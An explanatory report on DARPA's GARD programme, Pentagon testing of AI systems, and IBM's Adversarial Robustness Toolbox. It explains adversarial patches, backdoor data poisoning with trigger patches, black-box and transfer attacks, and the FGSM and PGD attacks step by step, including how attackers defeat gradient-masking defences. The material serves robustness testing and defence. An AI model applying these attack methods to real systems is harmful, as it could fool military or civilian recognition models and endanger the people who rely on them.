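# DARPA's GARD programme and the use of its adversarial robustness tools in Pentagon testing

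## Attacks on machine-learning models and how the Pentagon tests what it buys

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research programme on defending machine-learning models against inputs that an opponent has crafted to fool them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense (DoD), solicited proposals for it in 2019 and wound it down in 2024. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, gave the example of a sticker on a tank. If someone who knows how a recognition model works designs the sticker's pattern, the model may miss the tank in a photograph or, as Turek put it in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, "might misclassify that tank as a school bus".

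By then DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Whether anyone then used them to judge if an AI system was fit to buy depends on how the Department of Defense tests its purchases and which attacks its testers have reason to worry about.

### Kinds of attack

A machine-learning model learns from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build an image classifier, engineers feed labelled pictures (tank, truck, school bus) to a training algorithm, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The model picks up whatever regularities separate the labels, including some that mean nothing to a human viewer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives this as a possible explanation for why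 such models are so easy to fool.

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. In the standard digital version, the attacker starts with an image x that the model f correctly labels y and looks for a change δ, smaller than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ) ≠ y. The size of δ can mean the number of pixels that differ (ℓ0), the length of the change as a vector (ℓ2) or the largest change to any one pixel (ℓ∞). If ε is small enough, the altered image looks the same to a person. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, such as "school bus", and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

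Testers measure a model's resistance to attack by its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still gets right under a stated attack. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 images correctly, but only 40 after an attacker alters them, its robust accuracy under that attack is 40 per cent. A stronger attack might lower the figure, so a high score shows only that the model resisted the attacks the testers tried.

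Digital attacks change the numbers in an image file or a sensor feed, and the attacker therefore needs some way to get between the sensor and the model. A physical attack changes the scene in front of the sensor. Turek's sticker is an adversarial patch, a printed or inserted pattern that makes a model miss or misname an object. A patch makes no attempt at invisibility. It covers one region of the image, and within that region it can be as garish as the attacker likes. (A tester can also paste a patch into an image file, which is cheaper than printing one but leaves out the hard part.)

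A printed pattern is hard to design because it has to keep working as distance, angle and lighting change, and despite the limits of a real camera. Researchers have made patterns that do this, such as the printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and the black and white stickers that defeat a road-sign classifier, both described by Vassilev and colleagues. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced GARD, gave the example of an altered stop sign that a model classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Object detectors, which locate objects in a scene as well as name them, are harder to attack than classifiers because a detector considers many candidate boxes at different scales, and the attacker has to cause an error in each one.

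Data poisoning happens earlier, because it alters the data a model is trained on. Crude poisoning lowers the model's overall performance, and ordinary accuracy tests usually detect it. Backdoor poisoning is much harder to detect, because the model can perform normally on inputs that don't contain the attacker's trigger. In the first published version, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch. Researchers added it to some of the training images and changed the labels on those images to a class of their choosing. The trained model then gave that class as its answer whenever the patch appeared.

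An enemy can poison a military model's training data without breaking into a computer system. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, studied AI testing in the Air Force. Its *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) points out that an enemy can use camouflage and concealment to influence the pictures from which the Air Force's models will later learn. The committee also judged it intractable to test a model against every possible trigger. It proposed that testers use a simulated backdoor to make a model fail on purpose and check whether the system's monitoring software detects the failure.

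Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, so the attacker can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the model's answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and see the replies. The attacker can use confidence scores to estimate which changes help, or, if the replies contain only labels, search along the boundary where one label flips to another. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

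Few armies will let an enemy query their targeting software, so an attacker has to rely on a transfer attack. The attacker trains a substitute model, builds a white-box attack against it and uses the result on the real target. This can work because different models often learn similar boundaries between classes.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the specific defence it must defeat. Researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study in which adaptive attacks defeated 13 such defences. The defences that have lasted better have drawbacks. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a buyer who asks for robustness may get a model that performs somewhat worse when it is not under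 attack.

Experts disagree about how much these attacks should worry military testers. The National Academies committee found that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are "unlikely to be practical" against deployed Air Force systems with normal protections, and it considered conventional cyber intrusion more likely. Some civilian evidence supports this view. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation.

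But phishers work cheaply and at volume, while a state that wants to hide its armour can take more trouble. The committee itself conceded that an attack developed on an accessible model could transfer to a protected one, and that an enemy can manipulate the environment without any access to the model. White-box attacks that no enemy is likely to mount are also useful in testing, because they probe the worst case and show whether a defence does anything. That is a good argument for a researcher, but a programme manager with a fixed test budget could reasonably find it less compelling, so it matters what the rules require the manager to do.

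### Who tests, and when

Three offices recur in GARD's history. DARPA funds early, risky research and hands promising results to others. CDAO, formed in 2022, promotes the adoption of AI across the Department of Defense, issues guidance on testing it and works with other offices on common test tools. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the director's staff) chooses which systems to oversee and reports independently on whether they work in realistic conditions. CDAO also uses AI itself. It houses the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform built by Palantir, which *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes as the Pentagon's flagship AI-enabled software.

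The tests fall into four stages. DoD Instruction 5000.98 (2024) sets the policy for operational and live-fire testing, and the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains how developmental testing precedes them in the Air Force.

| Stage | Who runs it | What it examines | What it informs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor testing | The company building the system | Whether parts and software work as designed | Design fixes; later government decisions, if the data qualify |
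| Developmental testing | The programme office and service test centres | Technical specifications and compliance with the contract | Whether the system returns to its engineers or goes on to operational testing |
| Operational testing | An independent test agency in each military department | Whether typical military users can carry out missions with the system in realistic combat conditions | Fielding and full-rate production |
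| Live-fire testing | Organisations the programme manager names | Whether the system and its users survive attack, and whether a weapon has its intended effect | Production and fielding |

A single document, the test and evaluation master plan or an equivalent strategy on the faster buying routes, ties the stages together. According to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers, the plan covers test objectives and metrics, entry and exit criteria for each phase, funding sources, and the data required for each programme decision. An attack test left out of the plan has no obvious claim to funding or range time.

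Developmental testing seems the natural stage for using tools such as GARD's, because government engineers may have access to the model, which a white-box attack requires, and fixes are still fairly inexpensive. The National Academies committee wanted a well-resourced red team, meaning testers who play the enemy, to be working by this stage. But developmental testers measure a system against its specifications and contract. If neither mentions robust accuracy, a model that a printed patch can fool may still pass. The DoD guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends that developmental testers examine much more than accuracy, including emergent behaviour and whether users trust a system to the right degree. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategies of certain large programmes and advises the deciding officials on others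 under that office's oversight.

Under Instruction 5000.98, operational testers should use contractor and developmental data as much as they can, once a formal scoring process has found the data good enough. The results of an attack that a contractor runs in a laboratory could therefore, in principle, inform a decision to field the system years later. Contractors' staff may take part in an operational test only in the roles they would have once the system is deployed.

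Operational testing comes in five types, from an early assessment based largely on documents and existing data to follow-on tests after fielding. The most consequential is initial operational test and evaluation, which uses production-representative equipment and trained military operators. A major defence programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until DOT&E has sent its report on that test to the Secretary of Defense and the congressional defence committees. In the Air Force's traditional sequence, a system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

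Live-fire testing began as a way to find out what happens to a crew when something hits their vehicle, and DAU still gives potential user casualties as its main emphasis. The current definition also requires testers to consider "non-kinetic" threats, such as cyberattack and electromagnetic weapons. The department's rules on deliberate attacks on a model are in a companion document, Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

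Many AI systems do not go through this full procedure. Programmes on the "middle tier" route, which exists to field equipment quickly, hold an operational demonstration that has to match a full initial test only if the system is going straight into service. Software programmes must deliver new capabilities at least once a year, so operational testers are supposed to follow the work inside the development pipeline. In 2023 the National Academies committee concluded that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and acquiring AI. The few examples it knew of, such as Project Maven, involved AI that the service had added to systems already in use, outside the usual acquisition process. There may be no single moment at which anyone formally accepts such a model.

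Oversight has also shrunk. Breaking Defense reported in *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) that DOT&E lost nearly 100 civilian posts in the 2025 cuts. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier programmes in February 2026, according to Scanlon's *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

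### What would count as acceptance practice

Acceptance practice means the tests a system must normally undergo before the government accepts or fields it. Four kinds of evidence would show that a research tool had become part of that practice.

One is a rule that requires programme managers to test models against deliberate attacks, as distinct from testing for general cybersecurity or bad weather. Such a rule would create demand for testing tools without favouring any of them, since managers could comply using software from any source.

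Guidance or contracts that name the tool would be more specific. Contracts are stronger than guidance because a company that signs one requiring results from a particular tool owes the government those results, while a manager need not follow a guidebook's recommendation.

There should also be test reports that give results obtained with the tool, including the system tested, the attack used and the robust accuracy. This evidence is the easiest to misread when it is missing, because testers classify many of their findings. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how members of Congress demanded an explanation in August 2026 after DOT&E took all its public reports off its website. A published result would be good evidence that the tool was used, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it wasn't, and weaker now than it would have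 been a few years ago.

Finally, acceptance decisions have to depend on the results. The clearest example would be a numerical exit criterion, such as a minimum robust accuracy under a stated attack, and a system that officials held back or sent for repair for failing to meet it. Without such a case, a programme could run the tool, file the output and field the system regardless.

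## The GARD research programme: aims, measures and exclusions

DARPA called for proposals on 12 February 2019 and hoped to start work that December. The solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes an arms race that defenders were losing, in which newer attacks needed less and less knowledge of the model. Some theoretical work suggested that deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most image recognition, would always be vulnerable to such attacks.

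Adversarial training was the most promising defence at the time, but DARPA objected that it was slow and protected a model only against changes that were small by one chosen measure. A classifier trained to withstand slight changes to every pixel can still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few pixels, as a patch does. DARPA therefore refused to fund research aimed solely at particular attacks. It wanted defences that would work against whole classes of attack, including attacks published during the programme.

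### What DARPA asked for

GARD had three objectives: to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable and what makes them robust, to create general defences based on sound principles, and to build a framework for testing those defences in realistic scenarios. The framework was meant to show which defence works best in a given situation with the computing power available.

Bruce Draper, the computer scientist who ran GARD for most of its duration, thought the theory was the hardest part. In *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 podcast interview from the Open Source Initiative, he said that practice was ahead of theory and compared the field with encryption. A cryptographer can relate the length of a key to the security it gives. Nobody could do the equivalent for a defended model, so testers still had to attack it and see what happened.

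DARPA's list of attacks included evasion and data poisoning, white-box and black-box attacks, and transfer attacks, which defeat any defence that relies only on hiding the model. It also included changes to the physical scene, which researchers had studied much less than changes to image files. Every team developing defences had to work on still images and on either sound or video, using image collections at least as large as ImageNet, a public set of more than a million labelled photographs. Much of the earlier work had used datasets that DARPA considered too simple for learning much about large models.

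Hava Siegelmann, the programme manager who launched GARD, hoped for ideas from biology, and in DARPA's launch announcement gave the example of the immune system, which fights off an attack and remembers it for next time. In the solicitation, however, DARPA said it would judge a defence by how well it protected a model and would give no credit for resemblance to a living system.

DARPA divided the work between teams that would develop defences and a single contractor that would build the testbed to test them. An organisation chosen for the defence research could not hold any part of the testbed contract. This was to avoid a conflict of interest, since a company that writes both the defence and the test can favour its own product, even unintentionally. A government evaluator, whom DARPA would find separately, would design the scenarios and run the evaluations on the contractor's testbed.

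The plan covered 48 months in three phases:

- Phase 1 lasted 12 months and dealt with one sensor at a time. Teams defended models that classify images or find objects in them, and could choose between evasion and poisoning. The sound tests included telling apart 20 speakers who shared a language and accent.
- Phase 2 lasted 18 months and added several sensors of the same kind, such as multiple cameras, along with backdoors, black-box attacks and combinations of attacks.
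- Phase 3 also lasted 18 months. It mixed kinds of sensor, such as sound with video, brought in white-box attacks, and allowed defences that adapt or gather more data when something looks wrong.

Each phase had to include at least one evaluation in the physical world. The other scenarios could be digital or simulated.

### People and money

Draper took over from Siegelmann shortly before the research began. In the Open Source Initiative interview, Draper recalled that a colleague had just set up the project and then had to leave DARPA unexpectedly. Draper came from Colorado State University and had spent years on computer vision, the field in which the first of these attacks appeared. DARPA limits its programme managers to five years, and at the time of the interview Draper expected to leave in about six months. In April 2024, ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield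 Military AI* quoted another DARPA manager, Alvaro Velasquez, on the programme's aims.

Draper said GARD had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the defences, while companies and similar organisations did most of the work on testing. DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, credits the main public tools and materials to Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE (a non-profit that runs research centres for the government), the University of Chicago and Google Research. Two Six built Armory, the testbed. GARD also extended the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library of attacks and defences that IBM had started.

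Intel announced that it was the prime contractor for one GARD team, which it led with the Georgia Institute of Technology. The team worked on coherence, meaning whether the objects a detector reports fit together in space, over time and in meaning. For example, a truck that vanishes for one frame of a video and then returns would be suspicious. Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine learning spoofing* simplified this structure, describing Intel as the prime contractor for GARD, with 15 other organisations also taking part, among them SRI International, Johns Hopkins, MIT and Carnegie Mellon.

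Researchers at the University of Maryland wanted defences that did well in tests and also came with certifiable guarantees, according to *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, a notice from the university's computing institute, UMIACS. Such a guarantee is a mathematical proof that certain attacks cannot succeed, for example that no change smaller than a stated ε can alter the model's answer. It is much stronger evidence than surviving a list of known attacks, but covers only the attacks the proof describes.

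DARPA increased its commitment to Maryland from $186,000 to $3,077,884, according to HigherGov's *HR00112020007*, a page from a commercial database of government awards. HigherGov's *HR00112020009* lists an increase from $880,000 to $4,859,695 for the University of Southern California, whose project was called Learning Robust Representations. Both agreements began with a 12-month base period, the length of Phase 1, and DARPA extended them to May 2024. Maryland's ran about five months beyond the 48 months originally planned.

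Those two awards, to only two of the partners, total about $7.9 million. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for the whole programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing in fiscal 2025, because the work was ending. These are requests rather than spending, and they cover only the end of the programme, so they don't show GARD's total cost.

### Two measures of a defence

DARPA wanted to know how much of an attack's damage a defence repairs, and whether it does better than defences that already exist. Its two main measures use four accuracy figures for the same task:

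- N is the accuracy of the undefended model when nobody attacks it.
- P is the accuracy of the undefended model under attack.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.
- B is the accuracy under attack with a baseline defence, such as a standard form of adversarial training.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

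A score of 0 means that the defence did nothing, and 1 means that the model did as well under attack as it had without one. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) divides the same gain by the gain from the baseline:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

A DIBD score of 1 means the new defence is no better than the baseline defence. DARPA preferred DIBD for comparing results across scenarios because a scenario that is hard to defend usually lowers the baseline's performance too.

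Suppose a classifier gets 90 per cent of images right normally and 10 per cent under attack. A baseline defence raises accuracy under attack to 40 per cent and a new one raises it to 74 per cent, so N = 0.90, P = 0.10, B = 0.40 and M = 0.74. Then DFOM = 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80, and DIBD = 0.64 / 0.30 ≈ 2.13. The new defence has recovered four-fifths of the accuracy lost under attack, a little more than twice as much as the baseline recovered.

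DARPA raised its goals with each phase:

| Phase | Images: DFOM / DIBD | Sound and video: DFOM / DIBD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 | above 0.95 / 3 | above 0.95 / 100 |

The example meets both Phase 2 goals for images and misses both Phase 3 goals. No defence could reach the Phase 3 goals in this case, because the baseline is already too good. Even a perfect defence, with M equal to N, would have a DIBD of only 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.67.

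The Phase 3 goal for sound and video, a DIBD above 100, is stranger. With the same N and P, a defence can recover at most 0.80, so it can meet the goal only if the baseline recovers less than 0.008, raising accuracy from 10 per cent to less than 10.8 per cent. DARPA may have expected existing defences to be nearly useless for sound and video. It noted in the solicitation that the literature contained no physical attacks on audio models, or defences against them, and that most video methods treated a video as a series of still images.

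Still, a ratio with such a small denominator is very unstable. A defence that raises accuracy to 88 per cent has a DFOM of 0.975. It passes with a DIBD of 156 if the baseline reaches 10.5 per cent, but fails with a DIBD of 78 if the baseline reaches 11 per cent, a difference of five recordings in a test of 1,000. If the baseline has no effect, the formula divides by zero.

DARPA knew that scores would vary with the inputs testers happened to draw, and it asked for histograms as well as single figures. It also wrote that the targets must be "in the 90th percentile" of the values from random samples, which is ambiguous. Taken literally, a defence could meet this rule by beating the goal on only the best tenth of samples, but DARPA may have meant that nine samples in ten should beat it.

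The larger difficulty for anyone buying a system is that both measures are relative. Here is the worked example beside two other invented ones:

| Model | N | P | B | M | DFOM | DIBD | Highest image goals met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 2.13 | Phase 2 |
| Poor model, nearly full recovery | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 4.80 | Phase 3 |
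| Good model, partial recovery | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 2.00 | Phase 1 |

The poor model meets the programme's highest goals for images even though it gets 42 per cent of its inputs wrong under attack. The good model gets only 6 per cent wrong but doesn't get past Phase 1. An officer choosing between them would want the good model, and could identify it from M, the robust accuracy, but not from either ratio. The officer still couldn't tell from M whether a system is good enough to field, because that depends on what the system is for, how serious a mistake would be and what the user would do without it.

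Both formulas also omit the defended model's accuracy when it is not under attack, since N describes the undefended model. A defence could therefore score well on DFOM and DIBD however much it reduced ordinary accuracy. Draper acknowledged this trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy in the podcast interview.

These measures were still reasonable for research, because DARPA had to compare many teams on tasks of very different difficulty and see whether they were improving on earlier work. It also planned to record how much an attacker needed to know, how many queries or poisoned samples an attack took, and how much time, computing power and energy a defence used. DARPA said that a defence could beat its goal and still be impractical because it needed too much computation. But these measures were for judging research, and an acceptance test would need its own threshold.

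### What DARPA left out

DARPA excluded military datasets and attacks on military and other government systems from GARD. It described the programme as basic research into how machine-learning methods behave under general assumptions about an opponent. The scenarios would not imitate any particular Department of Defense system, and the programme would not focus on sensors specific to the department.

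By excluding military systems, DARPA could bring in universities and foreign researchers and give the software away. It expected most of the work to count as fundamental research, which researchers may normally publish without restriction, but warned that it would restrict results likely to disclose the performance of military systems. Draper wanted the work to reach beyond the military because an enemy could paralyse a city by attacking privately owned self-driving cars.

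The drawback was that GARD would produce no direct evidence about military models. A defence that protects a classifier of everyday photographs might not protect one that looks for vehicles in infrared video from a drone. The objects, sensor and training data differ, as do the places where an enemy could put a patch, so someone would have to run the tests again on the military model.

DARPA also barred its teams from devising new attacks to advance their research. They had to use published ones, and if there were too few, the government would negotiate changes to the work. The testbed contractor could add new attacks as they appeared and adapt them to a scenario, for instance by turning a digital attack into a physical one. The ban kept the programme focused on defence, but earlier defences had failed once somebody designed an adaptive attack against them, and no published attack could have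 been tailored to a new defence. How well new defences were tested would therefore depend largely on how freely the evaluators interpreted their permission to adapt attacks.

GARD also excluded ordinary cybersecurity, on the grounds that other programmes handled it better. It left out data theft, attacks on privacy, general resistance to random noise, and methods that only detect an attack. These limits were sensible for a research programme, but they leave a good deal uncovered for a military tester, including the conventional intrusions that the National Academies committee considered the more likely threat.

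Yet DARPA intended the testbed to be used outside the laboratory. By Phase 3 it was to be "ready for transition", the usual defence term for passing a research product to an organisation that will use or develop it. The contractor had to deliver the testbed in a form that others could use, and to maintain a library of published attacks and GARD defences. All the teams had to give DARPA source code and sample data. However, the published schedule contains only reviews and a final delivery, with no trial by a military test office.

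The two requirements are compatible if "ready" refers to the software. A testbed can be well built, well documented and able to accept any model a user gives it, without anyone having tried it on a military model. The recipient must then supply the model, the data, a believable threat and a pass mark. Turek seems to have seen it this way in 2024, when he said, in remarks quoted by DefenseScoop, that CDAO could customise the tools for the department's needs.

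DARPA made GARD's testbed, datasets and other tools public in December 2021, about two years after the research began (DARPA, 2021). The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, posted a summary of them the following May, with a link to the project's website (*GARD*, 2022). Military testers could therefore have known about the tools two years before the funding ended, but in the summary DOT&E recommended them to "interested researchers" and assigned no task to testers.

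Under Draper's plan, DARPA would stop funding the software after 2024, and the companies that had built it would continue their work, IBM on ART and Two Six on Armory. Draper hoped that an international community of open-source volunteers would have formed around both tools by then.

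## The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: how it attacks a model and what the result shows

IBM announced the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the Python library that GARD later extended, in April 2018, ten months before DARPA called for GARD proposals. The announcement, Nicolae and Sinn's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* (2018), uses the example of a giant panda photograph that a neural network classified as a capuchin monkey after the addition of noise too faint for a person to see. Armory, GARD's testbed, relies heavily on ART for its attacks, so the limits of those attacks also limit what a GARD result can show.

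### Who built it and who looks after it now

IBM donated ART to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source software, in summer 2020. The foundation's AI branch, LF AI & Data, promoted ART to its "Graduate" level in December 2021. Beat Buesser of IBM Research led the project at the time, and its contributors and users included people from Two Six, MITRE, Microsoft and General Motors.

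In 2021 DARPA described GARD's additions to the library as datasets, evaluation methods and "entire processes". In the Air & Space Forces Association's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Draper said of the library that GARD "made it better".

The project's front page, Trusted-AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.19*, credits a DARPA contract with supporting part of the work but doesn't identify which part. IBM Research's 2020 announcement, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, lists object detection, speech recognition and robustness certification among the additions in version 1.4. GARD had uses for all three, so DARPA may have paid for some of that work. IBM later worked with a CDAO programme of shared test software to build a version for military testers, the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART), according to DATAWorks' *Adversarial AI Testing &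 Evaluation*.

The toolbox's latest release is 1.20.1, from July 2025. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, the previous version added support for recent YOLO object detectors and dropped support for two old machine-learning frameworks. Development has slowed since then. beam's *Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained?* (2026) dates the last code change to November 2025 and classes the project as "dying", while OpenTrain dates the change to December 2025.

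That verdict seems too harsh. In October 2026 LFX Insights' *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, a Linux Foundation record, still listed the project as active, with three maintainers who could approve changes and a median response time of 30 days. It did mark the project down for slow development. People also still use the library. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counted 27,716 downloads in one month in mid-2026, some of them by automated systems. The older attacks will keep working, since their mathematics doesn't change, but a library that few people update will gradually fall behind new kinds of model and new defences.

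### Wrappers, attacks, defences and metrics

An attack written for one machine-learning framework normally won't run on a model built in another. To solve this, ART has the tester put the model inside a wrapper that offers the same few functions whatever the framework. Every attack in the library calls those functions.

One function returns the model's predictions. Another returns a gradient, a list with one number for each input value, showing how fast an output would change if that value rose slightly. White-box attacks need the gradient. If a contractor won't hand over the model but supplies a function that returns predictions, ART can wrap that function, but the tester can run only black-box attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes several of these, including HopSkipJump, which needs only the predicted label.

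The tester also has to give the wrapper the valid range of the inputs. Some programs store pixel brightness as a number from 0 to 255 and others as a number from 0 to 1. A limit of ε = 0.03 allows a change of about eight brightness levels on the 0-to-1 scale, but far less than one level on the 0-to-255 scale. A tester who applies this limit to images stored on the 0-to-255 scale will run an attack that barely changes them and then report a misleadingly high robust accuracy.

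ART began with evasion and soon covered poisoning. It now also covers extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, and inference, in which the attacker learns something about the training data. The project's LF AI site lists 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules.

Some of the defences retrain the model, as adversarial training does. Others clean up the input before the model receives it, change the model's output or try to detect an attack. Activation clustering, the defence against backdoors, relies on the fact that a poisoned image and a clean one can get the same label for different reasons. The software records the values in the network's last hidden layer for every training image with a given label, then sorts the images into two groups. If some of the images are poisoned, they tend to fall into one group. But the method produces two groups even when none are poisoned,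 so an analyst still has to decide whether either group looks suspicious, for instance from its size.

ART's metrics include empirical robustness, the average size of the smallest change that makes the model get an input wrong. Testers can measure robust accuracy without a special metric by counting the correct answers.

### Two attacks, step by step

Engineers train a model by adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) leaves the weights alone and changes the input to increase the loss:

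1. Run the input x through the model and calculate the loss L(x, y) for its label y.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value, written ∇ₓL(x, y).
3. Discard the sizes of these numbers and keep only their signs.
4. Move every input value by ε in the direction of its sign, then cut off anything outside the valid range.

As a formula, this is

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)))

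For a targeted attack, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, and the plus becomes a minus so that the loss for that label falls. FGSM calculates the gradient only once, so it is fast enough to use on every batch of images during adversarial training.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one large one. It usually starts from a random point within ε of the original input and repeats

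xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y)))

where α is the size of a step and Proj pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. The attack recalculates the gradient at every step, so it can change direction as it goes.

A model with only three inputs is enough to show how FGSM works. Suppose it calculates

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 1.2

and answers "tank" if the score is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) scores 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.30, so the answer is "tank". The attacker may move each value by 0.06. To lower the score, the attacker reduces x₁ and x₃, which have positive weights, and raises x₂, which has a negative one. The score falls by 0.06 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.36, to −0.06, and the tank disappears.

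Now suppose that chance picks the directions. There are eight possibilities:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | New score | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| down | up | down | −0.06 | not a tank |
| down | down | down | 0.06 | tank |
| up | up | down | 0.18 | tank |
| up | down | down | 0.30 | tank |
| down | up | up | 0.30 | tank |
| down | down | up | 0.42 | tank |
| up | up | up | 0.54 | tank |
| up | down | up | 0.66 | tank |

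Only one of the eight patterns changes the answer, and real noise would change it even less often because it rarely pushes every value to its limit. If each change is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.06 and 0.06, the answer flips about once in 288 tries.

The gap between the effects of an attacker's changes and random noise widens as the number of inputs grows. In a linear model with n weights of equal size, the attacker's changes all push the score the same way, so their combined effect grows in proportion to n. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the attacker's change would move the score about 388 times as far as typical random noise of the same strength. Deep networks aren't linear, but the example shows why a model can cope with grainy images and still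 fail against an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, puts noise in a separate category from changes that an attacker has optimised.

FGSM finds the worst permitted change to a linear model's input because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a curved model, it can miss that change. Suppose changing a single input by d gives a score of 0.30 − 24d + 400d², with d again limited to 0.06. The gradient at d = 0 is negative, so the attacker increases d. FGSM goes to 0.06 in one step, but the score there is 0.30 again, after falling and rising, and the attack fails. PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches a score of 0.10 after one step and −0.02 after two, and succeeds. A tester who ran only FGSM would record this input as safe.

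### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

A buyer would like to know the worst-case accuracy, meaning the share of inputs that the model gets right whatever the attacker does within the limit. An attack tries only some of the permitted changes, so a better attack might succeed on inputs where it fails. Because each success does prove that an input is vulnerable, the measured robust accuracy can be higher than the worst-case accuracy but not lower. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, warn that a weak attack can therefore give "a false sense of security".

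Running several attacks lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy, provided the tester counts an input as safe only if every attack on it fails. Suppose two attacks each defeat a model on 40 of 100 images it would otherwise get right, with 25 images in common. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60 per cent, but together they defeat the model on 55 images, so its robust accuracy is at most 45 per cent.

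AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is the best-known set of this kind. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it contains two forms of PGD that need no tuning, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a black-box attack. It remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of defences, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

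### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences raise robust accuracy mainly by breaking the attack. In the three-input example, suppose an engineer adds a step that rounds each input to the nearest 0.1 before the model scores it. ART includes a similar defence, feature squeezing, which stores each pixel with fewer bits. The original inputs are already multiples of 0.1, so the score is still 0.30. But a tiny change to any input no longer affects the score, so the gradient is zero. FGSM therefore leaves the inputs unchanged, and the defence appears perfect in the test.

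The earlier attack still works. It changes the input to (0.44, 0.46, 0.24), which the new step rounds to (0.4, 0.5, 0.2). The score is now −0.30, compared with −0.06 without the defence, so the defence has made the model more vulnerable to this change.

An attacker can recover the missing gradient by rounding as usual when calculating the score but ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient. The signs of the weights then reappear in the gradient, and FGSM succeeds. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation. ART can make a similar approximation for a defence the tester has registered in the wrapper, but not for one hidden in a contractor's own code. When a defence uses randomness instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, and ART has a wrapper for that too.

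For years, the inventors of defences like these wrongly believed they worked. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed without proof that they resisted white-box attacks. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of six to about zero and partly broke a seventh.

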